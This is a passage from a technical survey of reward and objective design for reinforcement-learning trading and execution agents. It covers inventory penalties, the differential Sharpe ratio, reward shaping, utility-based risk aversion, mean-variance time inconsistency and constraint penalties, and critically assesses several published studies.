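If the midpoint is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, symmetric damping leaves the agent's average reward unchanged, so it does not discourage the agent from holding shares. In that case, asymmetric damping lowers the average reward by ½δ times the size of the agent's inventory times the average size of a price move, so it acts as an inventory penalty that rises with volatility.

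Spooner and Savani tested the rewards on ten European shares, using order-book data from January to August 2010. The agents trained on about 120 days and then traded on 40 later days. Their orders could not move prices. With δ at 0.6, asymmetric damping made daily profit less variable for all ten shares. For HSBC, the standard deviation fell from 155 to 11 and average daily profit rose from −12 to 14, all in units of 10,000 average spreads. For Santander, the standard deviation fell from 256 to 13, but average profit also fell, from 40 to 6.

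The results therefore support only part of Spooner and Savani's claim of "higher and more consistent returns". Average profit rose for five of the ten shares, and with so few test days many of the averages are too noisy to rank. Symmetric damping made profit more variable for nine shares. Asymmetric damping also made training more stable, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate learning rather than a better objective. Spooner and Savani suggest that large swings in inventory value make it hard for the agent to learn what its actions are worth.

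A designer can also penalize inventory directly. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the number of shares the agent owns or owes. They report that this makes profits less variable but lower on average. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) penalizes the square of the inventory, so the penalty for holding 2,000 shares is four times the penalty for holding 1,000. It combines this penalty with damped profit and a reward for trading at good prices.

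In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) compared several rewards using the same neural network and simulated market. Each agent traded in 150 two-hour test sessions. His own reward subtracts a penalty that depends on the agent's inventory relative to its cash. All the rewards below also deduct the cost of reducing inventory with aggressive orders.

| Reward | Final value of cash and shares (start = 100) | Average inventory |
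|---|---|---|
| Spread income only | 83.4 | 16,569 |
| Spread income minus a fixed charge per share held | 101.1 | −32 |
| Profit with asymmetric damping, δ = 0.1 | 116.7 | 2,975 |
| Profit minus his penalty, weak setting | 128.3 | −183 |
| Profit minus his penalty, strong setting | 101.8 | −8 |

The agent rewarded only for spread income did worst because its reward ignored falls in the value of its inventory. This reward differs from Spooner and Savani's raw profit, which counts gains and losses on inventory. The size of the agent's loss is uncertain because the thesis also gives a change of −0.5%, which does not match the final value. In a separate test, an agent rewarded for full profit without any penalty finished at 124. A weak penalty therefore seems to have raised profit slightly, while strong ones removed nearly all of it.

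The comparison favours Fernández Vicente's own reward because he tried it at four settings and each rival at only one. For asymmetric damping, he set δ to 0.1, far below the 0.6 in Spooner and Savani's main comparison. His comparison is good evidence that the size of the penalty matters, but weaker evidence that his formula is the best.

### Return, log return and the differential Sharpe ratio

For a fund that wants its money to compound over many years, the log return in each period is a better reward than the percentage return. An agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and the sum of percentage returns can misstate how much a portfolio has grown. If a portfolio worth €100 gains 50% and then loses 50%, the percentage returns add up to zero, yet only €75 is left. The log returns, ln 1.5 and ln 0.5, add up to about −0.29, which is ln 0.75 and so matches the 25% loss.

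Log return also mildly penalizes volatility, which a sum of percentage returns does not. For small returns r, ln(1 + r) is roughly r − r²/2, so a more volatile portfolio scores lower even if its average return is the same. Many clients want more caution than log return provides, and a mandate that limits volatility needs a reward that penalizes it more strongly.

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk, but only over a whole period, so AlphaPortfolio receives its reward at the end of the year. In the late 1990s, John Moody, Matthew Saffell and colleagues proposed the differential Sharpe ratio, which rewards the agent at every step for how much its latest return changes a running Sharpe ratio.

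The calculation uses a running average of returns, A, and a running average of squared returns, B. When a return R arrives, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) gives the reward as

D = (B·ΔA − ½A·ΔB) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

where A and B are the averages before the new return, ΔA is R − A and ΔB is R² − B. The formula is easier to read in terms of the current Sharpe ratio, S = A/√(B − A²), and the number of standard deviations by which the new return exceeds the average, z = (R − A)/√(B − A²). It then becomes

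D = z + ½S(1 − z²)

When the daily Sharpe ratio is 0.1, or about 1.6 annualized, a gain three standard deviations above average gives a reward of 2.6, and an equally unusual loss gives −3.4. The reward peaks at a gain 1/S standard deviations above average, where S is the daily Sharpe ratio, and larger gains lower it. The peak is at ten standard deviations when S is 0.1, but at only two when S is 0.5. At the higher ratio, the agent therefore has one way to game the ratio, by avoiding large gains.

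After each return, A and B move a small fraction of the way towards the new values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) sets this fraction at about 1/252, which gives the averages an effective window of roughly a trading year. The same return can therefore produce different rewards depending on earlier returns, so the agent should observe A and B as part of its state.

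*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) adds a penalty for any increase in the portfolio's fall from its peak. Its printed formula for the differential Sharpe ratio omits the term ½S, which depends on the agent's earlier returns but not on the latest one. Omitting this term lowers the reward most for agents with a good record, so the formulas with and without it may rank policies differently.

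*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* reports that Moody and Saffell, and later Dempster and Leemans, found that the method produces more consistent returns than maximising profit. However, a manager whom clients judge against an index needs a reward based on returns relative to that index. One such reward is the information ratio, which divides the average excess return by its volatility. *Objective Driven Portfolio Construction Using Reinforcement Learning* offers it as an alternative to the Sharpe ratio.

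### Reward shaping

Some of these rewards arrive late. Nobody knows the day's VWAP or closing price until the market closes, and a market maker rewarded only for changes in its cash gets no reward for a gain on its inventory until it sells. Delayed rewards slow training because it is hard to tell which action earned them. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

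Their method assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The agent's policy cannot affect the first state. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the final term vanishes and every policy receives the same extra total. A trading order ends at the close, so the designers have to make sure that the final potential is the same for every policy, for instance by setting it to zero.

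Suppose the broker wants to speed up learning and pays the agent 3 cents for every share it sells. With a spread of 2 cents, selling 1,000 shares and buying them back costs €20 if the price does not move. The agent collects a bonus of €30, so it makes €10 on each cycle. A safe version sets the potential at minus 3 cents for every unsold share, with γ equal to 1. The agent still receives €30 when it sells the shares, but loses €30 when it buys them back. If the order is complete by the close, the bonus always totals €3,000.

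*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clarifies that single steps in such a cycle can still earn extra reward, but the agent cannot raise its total by repeating the cycle. According to the theorem's converse, as stated in *Robusta* (2021), any bonus that does not have the potential form leads to the wrong policy for some combination of environment and original reward. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular market, but the designers have to check this for their own case.

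Cheridito and Weiss reward their market-making agent in each step with its cash flow plus the change in the value of its inventory at the midpoint price. The change in value is a shaping term that cancels over the trading period, so it doesn't change the best policy. At the end, a market order sells any inventory above a set limit, and the final reward replaces the midpoint value of those shares with the price they fetched. Without this correction, the agent could earn the midpoint price for a large holding that it could never sell at that price. Cheridito and Weiss also add a penalty on inventory, which does not cancel, to change the best policy.

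Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that another extension, a method for converting other bonuses into potential form, turned out to alter the best policy. The researchers who found the problem proposed reducing the bonus to zero during training.

Even when shaping is safe in theory, the guarantee covers only the best policy, not the policy that limited training will produce.

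### Tests of rewards against each other

Bertašius (2025), in *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared five kinds of reward for trading euros against dollars. He used prices at 15-minute intervals from January 2022 to May 2025, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for evaluation. The network and training settings were the same throughout. Each agent trained for 50 episodes, and he repeated the training with five random seeds. He then chose the most promising variant of each kind:

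- **Profit:** the change in the account's value.
- **Risk-adjusted:** a Sortino ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only downside volatility, over the last 100 periods.
- **Weighted mix:** profit minus penalties for volatility, trading costs and falls from the peak.
- **Self-rewarding:** the higher of an expert's score and a score from a second neural network trained to imitate it.
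- **Imitation:** the agent's profit minus that of an expert who already knows the trend.

| Reward | Return (± standard deviation) | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall, as share of starting balance | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 9.3% ± 1.5 | 1.14 | 7.6% | 186 |
| Risk-adjusted | 2.2% ± 0.4 | 0.30 | 10.0% | 273 |
| Weighted mix | 6.6% ± 1.1 | 0.96 | 4.0% | 959 |
| Self-rewarding | 6.3% ± 2.0 | 0.77 | 8.6% | 353 |
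| Imitation | −3.1% ± 1.2 | −0.34 | 11.5% | 53 |

Surprisingly, the agent trained on a risk-adjusted reward had a much lower Sharpe ratio and a larger fall in value than the one trained on profit. Bertašius concludes that traders should prefer profit-centred rewards unless they have strict limits on risk. But his risk-adjusted reward pays the agent the level of a rolling ratio in every period, so each return affects 100 successive rewards. Maximising the sum of those levels is not the same as maximising the ratio calculated over all periods. He did not test the differential Sharpe ratio as a reward.

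The imitation agent is rewarded for its own profit minus the expert's. Trades in this simulator do not move prices, so the expert's profit should not depend on what the agent does. If so, subtracting it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and the best policy is the same as for an agent rewarded for its own profit alone. The two agents nevertheless finished about 12 percentage points apart. Most of that gap is probably learning error. The average reward per step ranged from about 0.5 for the self-rewarding agent to a few millionths for the imitation agent, and a learning rate that suits one scale may not suit the other.

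There are other reasons to treat the ranking with caution. Bertašius evaluated a saved model after every episode and reported the best one, apparently on the same data he used to select it, which would inflate all the returns. He also describes a simulator that charges trading costs but later says the study excludes them. This inconsistency matters most for the weighted mix, which traded five times as often as the profit agent. Bertašius also writes that the profit reward had the smallest fall, but in his own figures the weighted mix did.

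Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, propose a different mixture:

reward = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside volatility + w₃ × (return above a benchmark ÷ β) + w₄ × (return above the safe rate ÷ β)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and the weights w₁ to w₄ represent the investor's priorities. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the reward rises with return, falls with risk and stays within bounds. Their argument for the bounds assumes β is at least 0.3. That is reasonable for most single shares, but their agent can hold cash or bet against a share, which can make β close to zero or negative. A return of 10% above the safe rate adds 0.1 to the last ratio when β is 1, and 1.0 when β is 0.1. When β is negative, the same gain counts as a loss.

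Srivastava and colleagues tested the agent with a charge of 0.1% per trade. Its profit on Nvidia shares peaked at 42%, and its largest fall was 8%. Rival strategies on a commercial trading platform reached at most 38%, with falls of up to 15%. On Costco shares, profit peaked at 22% for the agent and 20% for the rival strategies. The agent also earned 36.4% a year on Broadcom shares. The researchers compare this return with the historical average of the S&P 500, but not with the return from holding Broadcom shares.

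Srivastava and colleagues say that single-measure rewards encourage agents to exploit the measure, and that changing the weights in their mixed reward makes an agent more cautious or more aggressive. They give no figures for the effect of the weights. They also did not train the same agent on return or the Sharpe ratio alone, so they have not shown that the mixture works better than simpler rewards.

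## Stating risk and time preferences in the objective

Suppose one policy always costs the pension fund €2,500 per order, while another costs nothing in 99 orders out of 100 and €250,000 in the remaining one. Both cost €2,500 on average, so they are equally good for an agent that maximises its average total reward, but most funds would care a great deal about the difference. Bacoyannis and colleagues consider standard reinforcement learning insufficient for this reason. They write that traders care about "the tails of the distributions of outcomes" as well as good averages, and propose building the client's attitude to risk into the quantity that the agent maximises.

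### Utility and the certainty equivalent

A utility function U assigns a value to each possible outcome. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) summarises, anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain outcome X is the sure amount with the same utility:

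CE(X) = U⁻¹( E[U(X)] )

For example, with U(x) = √x, an even chance of €0 or €100 has an average utility of 5, so its certainty equivalent is €25, half the average payoff.

Work on trading agents often uses exponential utility, U(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a, which gives

CE(X) = −(1/a) · ln E[e^(−aX)]

The number a is the client's risk aversion. As a approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the plain average, and as a grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible outcome. A negative a describes someone who seeks risk. When outcomes follow a normal distribution, as *Deep Hedging* (2022) points out, exponential utility amounts to the mean-variance objective:

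CE(X) = mean − (a/2) · variance

Suppose the broker can sell the fund's shares on either of two schedules. Schedule A costs 5 basis points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Schedule B is faster and costs 8 basis points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, or €500 on this order.) Because these are costs, the risk term is added instead of subtracted. At a = 0.01, A is equivalent to a sure cost of 5 + 0.005 × 400 = 7 basis points and B to 8.1, so the client prefers A. At a = 0.02, A rises to 9 and B only to 8.25, so the client prefers B. The preference switches at a = 0.016, where B's extra 3 basis points of average cost equal its reduction in the risk term, (a/2) × (400 − 25).

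### What each risk measure counts

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so an objective that subtracts it penalises results above the mean as much as results equally far below it. Such an objective can even lead a client to turn down free money. A free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of €10,000 adds €100 to the mean and 990,000 to the variance, so a client whose objective is the mean minus a thousandth of the variance would refuse it.

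Two other measures consider only bad outcomes:

- **Value at risk (VaR)** at 95% is the cost that the order will stay within 95% of the time.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** at 95% is the average cost in the worst 5% of cases.

The choice between them matters most when outcomes are not normally distributed. Suppose schedule C costs 3 basis points in 99% of orders and 203 in the other 1%, perhaps because it relies on a source of buyers that occasionally disappears. Its mean and standard deviation are almost the same as A's.

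| Cost in basis points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 5 | 19.9 |
| Mean plus (a/2) × variance, a = 0.02 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Certainty equivalent, exponential utility, a = 0.02 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 24.5 |
| 95% VaR | 37.9 | 16.2 | 3.0 |
| 95% CVaR | 46.3 | 18.3 | 43.0 |

VaR ranks C first because the disaster happens less than 5% of the time. An agent trained to minimise VaR would therefore favour schedules like C, even if the disaster cost ten times as much. The mean-variance formula gives A and C the same score. Exponential utility separates them because it depends on the whole distribution, and it rates C as by far the worst of the three.

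CVaR also reflects the disaster, but *Deep Hedging* objects that it grows only in proportion to the position. Under exponential utility with normally distributed outcomes, doubling a position quadruples the risk penalty instead of doubling it. This steeper growth seems more realistic for a trader, since a large position is harder to sell in a crisis.

Spooner (2021), in *Algorithmic Trading and Reinforcement Learning*, adds the practical requirement that people be able to interpret a risk-sensitive objective. He proposes a measure based on lower partial moments, which count only how far results fall below a threshold. A client can probably discuss "losses beyond €10,000" more easily than a value of the parameter *a*.

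### Learning from certainty equivalents

An ordinary value function adds the next reward to the value of the following state and takes the average. Bacoyannis and colleagues replace this average with a certainty equivalent. With s for the state and d for the agent's decision, their equation is

CE(sᵢ, dᵢ) = U⁻¹ E[ U( rᵢ₊₁ + max CE(sᵢ₊₁, dᵢ₊₁) ) ]

- **rᵢ₊₁** is the uncertain reward from the current decision.
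- **max CE(sᵢ₊₁, dᵢ₊₁)** is the certainty equivalent of everything that follows, if the agent makes the best decision in the state it reaches.
- **U** turns the sum of these two amounts into utility, **E** averages over what may happen next, and **U⁻¹** turns the result back into euros.

If U(x) = x, this is the ordinary equation. Suppose the agent has one block of shares left. It can sell now for a sure €49,900, or wait and receive €50,500 or €49,500 with equal probability. An agent with U(x) = x waits, because waiting brings in €50,000 on average. With exponential utility and a = 0.001 per euro, waiting has a certainty equivalent of €49,880, so the agent sells now. The calculation for the previous step then uses the €49,900.

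With exponential utility, this backward calculation gives the same result as applying the utility to the day's total, because e^(−a(r + c)) splits into e^(−ar) × e^(−ac). *Deep Hedging* notes that only exponential utility and the plain average have this property. If a designer uses a square root in the equation instead, the agent will still learn a policy, but generally not the best one for a client whose utility is the square root of the total.

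Another method, from Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, RBC Borealis, keeps ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, but applies a utility function to every prediction error. A concave function gives more weight to outcomes that are worse than predicted than to those that are better. The institute tested several such agents in a market simulator. When an adversary disturbed the market, an agent trained against that adversary reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for an agent without this training. When randomly trading agents disturbed the market instead, the ratios were 1.07 and 0.95. The first agent had an advantage in the first comparison because it had trained against the same adversary. Neither comparison includes an agent that ignores risk, so the tests do not show how much risk aversion contributed.

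### Impatience and risk

Designers usually choose the discount factor γ by hand. Bacoyannis and colleagues argue that in their equation it emerges from risk aversion, because outcomes further in the future are more uncertain.

Discounting only roughly captures risk that grows with delay. Suppose a reward averages €100 whenever it arrives, but its variance grows by 1,000 with every hour of waiting. With risk aversion a = 0.02 per euro and normally distributed outcomes, its certainty equivalent falls to €90, €80 and €70 over the first three hours. Discounting with γ = 0.9 gives similar values of €90, €81 and €73. But the certainty equivalent reaches zero after ten hours and then turns negative, while the discounted value stays positive. If the reward were certain, waiting would not lower its certainty equivalent, but discounting would still reduce its value.

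Discounting and risk aversion have opposite effects on costs. Discounting shrinks a €100 cost two hours away to €81, but if the cost is equally uncertain, risk aversion raises it to €120. If the discount factor γ is well below 1, an agent that mostly incurs trading costs will learn to postpone them, which is the opposite of what a nervous client wants. It is safer to use γ only for time preferences, such as interest on the money tied up in a position, and to express urgency through the risk-aversion parameter a.

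Combining discounting with exponential utility takes some care. If the designer simply multiplies the future certainty equivalent by γ, the agent applies a risk aversion of a/γ to the discounted rewards one step later, a/γ² to those after that, and so on. With γ at 0.99, risk aversion is 2.7 times as high after 100 steps. The theory for discounted, risk-averse trading agents is quite new. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) finds that research has neglected discounted problems with this utility, and presents what it describes as the first Q-learning-style algorithms for them, using a 1975 formulation by Porteus that requires consistency between stages. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies the related problem of learning from recorded data.

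### Penalising squared gains instead of variance

Many designers skip utility functions and subtract a risk penalty from each reward. They can't easily use variance, because it depends on how far each gain lies from an average that the agent does not yet know. A common shortcut is to penalise the squared gain. Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning*, show that this changes the preference, since

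average squared gain = variance + (average gain)²

The shortcut therefore penalises the agent for expecting to make money. Suppose a manager chooses a position w in a share whose return, above that of a safe asset, has mean m and standard deviation s. The mandate is to maximise mw − ks²w², where k sets the weight on variance. The best position is

w = m / (2ks²)

With squared gains, the agent maximises mw − k(s² + m²)w² instead and takes the position

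w = m / (2k(s² + m²))

With m = 0.05, s = 0.2 and k = 1, the manager wants 62.5% of the fund in the share, but the agent holds 58.8%. More training will not close this gap, because 58.8% is optimal under the objective the agent was given.

Multiplying k by 1 − ν, where ν = m²/(s² + m²), corrects this. Here ν is 0.059, so k becomes 0.941 and the position returns to 62.5%.

The shortcut's error depends on how large the mean m is relative to the standard deviation s. If they are equal, the shortcut halves the position. Over short steps the error almost disappears, because the mean shrinks faster than the standard deviation. For the same share with daily decisions, the position is only about 0.025% too small.

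A portfolio of several shares is harder to correct, because no single factor turns squared gains into variance for every portfolio. Tavakoli and colleagues find a factor that works at the best portfolio. The designer divides k by 1 + 2kg, where g is that portfolio's expected return. The designer also needs to divide trading costs by 1 + 2kg, or the agent gives them too much weight and its turnover changes. Because g depends on the portfolio the designer is trying to find, the correction may start from an estimate in practice.

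A step-by-step variance penalty also mismeasures total risk when returns on different days are correlated, because it omits the covariance between them. If two daily gains each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their sum has a variance of 3, but the daily variances add up to only 2. The penalty likewise ignores the reduction in total risk from a position that tends to gain when later prospects get worse. Rescaling k does not correct this, because the covariance is still missing.

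This substitution is easy to make by accident. RBC Borealis prints its risk-averse objective without the logarithm that belongs before the average, and equates it to the mean plus a multiple of the variance. Without the logarithm, the second term is a multiple of the average squared total. The full formula still ranks policies correctly, because taking a logarithm does not change their order. But training an agent on only the first two terms of the printed objective would penalise squared gains.

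### Why a mean-variance plan can change halfway

Suppose a fund will gain or lose €10 on Monday with equal probability. On Tuesday it can stake any number of units on a bet that wins €4 or loses €2 per unit with equal probability. The client's score is the mean of the two-day result minus 1/36 of its variance.

Before Monday's result is known, the best plan for Tuesday is to stake 1 unit after a gain and 3 after a loss. This has the same average profit as always staking 2, but it reduces the variance from 136 to 126 by bringing the good and bad results closer together. By Tuesday morning, Monday's result is known and no longer adds to the variance. The best stake is then 2 units, whatever happened on Monday, so the fund will want to abandon its plan.

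Economists call such a goal time-inconsistent. The average of tomorrow's averages equals today's average, but the average of tomorrow's variances falls short of today's variance because it leaves out the variance that tomorrow's news will resolve. *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) traces the inconsistency to variance's lack of this averaging property. For the same reason, the usual backward calculation cannot find the plan that was best at the start.

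There are two standard solutions. A precommitted policy is the one that scores best at the start, and the investor sticks to it. Li and Ng derived its formula for many periods in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection* (2000) by embedding the problem in one that uses squared wealth, as *A Geometric Approach to Multiperiod Mean Variance Optimization* explains. Designers can therefore use squared quantities as long as they set the weights correctly. An equilibrium policy treats the investor at each date as a separate player, who makes the best choice given what the later players will do. Basak and Chabakauri derived this solution in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* (2010).

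Vigna (2020), in *On time consistency for mean-variance portfolio selection*, compares the two for an investor who divides money between a share and a safe asset. If the safe asset pays no interest, the amounts in the share are

precommitted: (δ/σ) · (x₀ − x + e^(δ²T)/(2α))

equilibrium: (δ/σ) · 1/(2α)

Here x₀ is the initial wealth, x is the current wealth, T is the horizon in years and α is the weight on variance. The share has a Sharpe ratio of δ and a volatility of σ. The equilibrium investor always holds the same euro amount of the share and behaves exactly like someone with exponential utility and a = 2α. The precommitted investor behaves like someone aiming for wealth of x₀ + e^(δ²T)/(2α), who buys more shares after a loss and fewer after a gain.

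Vigna also considers an investor who works out a new precommitted plan at every moment and follows each one only for an instant. The table compares all three for δ = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and a ten-year horizon.

| Policy | Initial amount in the share (equilibrium = 1) | Change in that amount after losing €1 | Initial score above the safe asset, times α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 2.46 | +€1.50 | 0.365 |
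| Equilibrium | 1 | None | 0.225 |
| Constantly replanned | 2.46 | None | 0.099 |

A firm that often recalculates a precommitted policy from its current wealth ends up close to the strategy in the third row, perhaps without intending to. With these figures and a horizon of more than about twelve years, constant replanning would score lower at the start than keeping everything in the safe asset. But the ranking depends on the date, and after about 1.3 of the ten years, the replanning investor can expect a higher score than the equilibrium investor. Vigna concludes that no choice is universally right.

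Equilibrium policies can take more or less risk than precommitted ones. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) finds that they tend to take less risk over long horizons, but over short horizons the equilibrium policy was noticeably riskier when the objective used squared VaR. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) uses a version of mean-variance designed never to penalise extra money. Its equilibrium policy holds more shares than the one under standard mean-variance.

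A mandate to "maximise return minus a penalty for variance" could mean either a precommitment policy or an equilibrium policy. Precommitment suits a client who judges the result once, at the end, and cannot change the instructions. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimisation* (2019) gives the example of an investor bound by an agreement with creditors. If trustees review the fund every quarter, equilibrium is the more natural reading, because the policy will still make sense to them at each review. They might be alarmed to find a precommitment agent had added €1.50 to its shareholding for every euro it lost, even if that was the best plan under the original formula.

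The same question comes up within a single order. A precommitted agent selling for the pension fund would have a reason to sell faster after the price rises, using some of the gain to cover the added market impact, and to sell more slowly after the price falls. The agent can keep to such a plan more reliably than a person can, but the client can still cancel it partway through.

### Who sets the risk parameter

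The client bears the risk of an agency order, so the client should decide how much to accept. The broker still has to translate the client's urgency level into a number. If the broker's staff are judged on average cost, they have an incentive to set that number too low, because slow schedules look cheaper on average and the client takes the extra risk.

A firm can estimate *a* by offering the client choices. If the model's assumptions hold, a client who picks schedule A over B has an *a* below 0.016, and a few more pairs would narrow the range. For an investor with a fixed horizon, the firm can instead ask for a target and calculate α from it. With δ = 0.3 and a ten-year horizon, a client who starts with €100 and names a target of €150 has an α of about 0.025. The client should know that the precommitted policy for this target produces only about €130 on average.

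Two small mistakes can undo this work:

- **Units:** a risk aversion of 0.016 per basis point on the €5 million order is 0.000032 per euro. On a €50 million order, the same aversion per euro is 0.16 per basis point. A broker who stores one value per client in basis points treats a client's euro losses as less serious when the order is larger.
- **Conventions:** some formulas multiply variance by a/2 and others by a single weight such as k or α. If a client's a is 0.01 and someone enters it as k, the agent behaves as if a were 0.02 and chooses B instead of A.

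The client may also change their mind. *Deep Hedging* trains a single agent across many levels of risk aversion, so the firm can update the level or correct a poor first guess without retraining. The firm can also show the client how the agent would behave at several levels before choosing one.

### Goals that do not share a unit

All of this assumes that one number can rank the outcomes. Bacoyannis and colleagues doubt it, because the value of a trade has several dimensions that are often incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit. For example, the pension fund wants to get a good price and keep its order secret, but nobody knows how to value that secrecy in euros.

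*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) develops this objection in reply to David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who had argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. The paper argues that a weighted combination may not capture what the user values. Suppose one policy scores 10 for price and 0 for secrecy, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, the third policy scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. A weighted sum will therefore never select the third policy, although a client who needs at least 3 on both goals would accept only that one.

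Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each goal, but this changes little by itself. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that a weighted sum of several rewards is equivalent to one ordinary reward, so designers need a different rule, such as maximising the lowest score. That rule would determine the trade-off between goals, but it also produces a single number. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the main multi-objective methods still optimise a single quantity built from the separate rewards.

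The dispute is therefore partly about what "scalar" means. An agent that must choose one policy needs some way to rank policies, and a number can usually express that ranking. The number need not be a weighted sum of rewards collected step by step, which is what ordinary training maximises. The objection is right on this narrower point. The mean-variance goal is an example from finance, since the variance of final wealth is not such a sum either.

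The stronger practical argument for separate rewards is that the client can decide later how to weigh the goals. *Scalar reward is not enough* describes agents that learn policies for several possible preferences at once. A broker could then let the fund choose from these policies, leaving out any that another policy beats on one goal and at least matches on the rest. People often find it easier to choose between results than to set weights in advance.

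A long list of goals makes this harder. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that most methods handle two to four objectives and that it is uncertain how well they work with more. Their method compresses the list while the agent learns, and one of their tests had sixteen objectives. A broker's mandate could easily contain more than four goals, but the broker's legal duties should not be among them, because a menu that trades lawfulness against price would include options the broker is not allowed to sell.

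## Stating limits as constraints

A client may accept some risk for a better average price, but a cap on holdings or a ban on buying sets a limit on what the agent may do. The firm has to decide whether breaking that limit should reduce the agent's reward (a soft constraint) or be impossible (a hard constraint). Bacoyannis and colleagues need both, because client instructions and regulation give them a hierarchy of soft constraints as well as outright prohibitions.

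### What each limit binds

How a firm can impose a limit depends on what a program must know to check it.

| The limit binds | Example | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| A single order | No sale below €49.50 | The order itself |
| A position | At most 10,000 shares of inventory | Current holdings and orders still waiting in the book |
| A trading day | Sell exactly 100,000 shares by the close | Everything since the open, and what is still possible before the close |
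| A probability of loss | At most a 5% chance of losing over €100,000 | A model of outcomes that have not happened |

A position limit check has to treat waiting buy orders as if they had already traded. For example, a market maker with 9,000 shares and a cap of 10,000 may have two buy orders waiting, each for 800 shares. Either order could trade without a breach, but if both do, the market maker holds 10,600 shares.

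A limit that applies to the whole day can also become impossible to meet before the day ends. Suppose the agent must sell all its shares by the close, the broker caps sales at 1,000 shares a minute, and 30,000 shares remain with 20 minutes left. Even if the agent sells at the cap every minute, it can sell only 20,000 of them in time. To prevent this, the program has to check throughout the day that the number of unsold shares never exceeds 1,000 times the minutes left.

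Some client instructions don't specify which kind of limit they are. An example is currency neutrality, the instruction to keep the amount sold roughly equal to the amount bought. If S is the value sold so far and B the value bought, the limit is

|S − B| ≤ b

The word "roughly" does not give a value for b, and the instruction does not specify when the limit applies. If it applies only at the close, the agent can sell €10 million of shares in the morning and buy €10 million in the afternoon. A 1% rise in the market in between would cost the client about €100,000. If the limit applies at every moment and b is €200,000, the same rise would cost at most about €2,000.

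A breach of a probability limit is hard to detect. An agent exactly at a 5% limit would average 12 or 13 bad days in a year of 250 trading days, but 16 could easily occur by chance.

### Penalties and the price of a breach

The simplest way to impose a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − κ·c

Here c measures the breach and κ (kappa) is the penalty per unit of breach. Suppose an extra lot (a standard trading quantity) earns the agent $12 but takes it over its position limit, and the penalty for that breach is $10. The agent still gains $2, so an agent that has learned the stated reward correctly will breach the limit every time.

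The form of the penalty also matters. If the $10 is a flat charge for exceeding the limit, five extra lots earn $60 and still cost only $10, so the agent has a reason to go far over the limit. If the charge is $10 for each lot over the limit, five extra lots leave a net gain of only $10, but the agent still has no reason to stop.

Raising the penalty to $13 prevents this breach, but not one that earns $20. A penalty rules out every breach only if it exceeds the largest gain a breach could bring in any market, which the designers are unlikely to know. They could choose an enormous penalty, but rare, huge penalties make learning unstable and can teach the agent to avoid trading altogether.

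### Constrained decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process, the firm sets a budget for breaches and the training program finds the price. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) In the form given by *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ·cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ qₖ for every limit k

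where cₖ is the cost that measures breaches of limit k, and qₖ is the budget for it. With a single limit, the usual method is to maximise

expected reward − κ × (expected cost − q)

where κ is now a Lagrange multiplier, a price that changes during training. After each round, the program updates it:

κ ← max(0, κ + η × (measured cost − q))

The multiplier κ rises when the agent's cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, and the step size η sets how quickly κ changes. According to the survey, PPO-Lagrangian is the dominant method in practice. It scores each action by how much the action improved the reward, minus κ times how much the action increased the cost.

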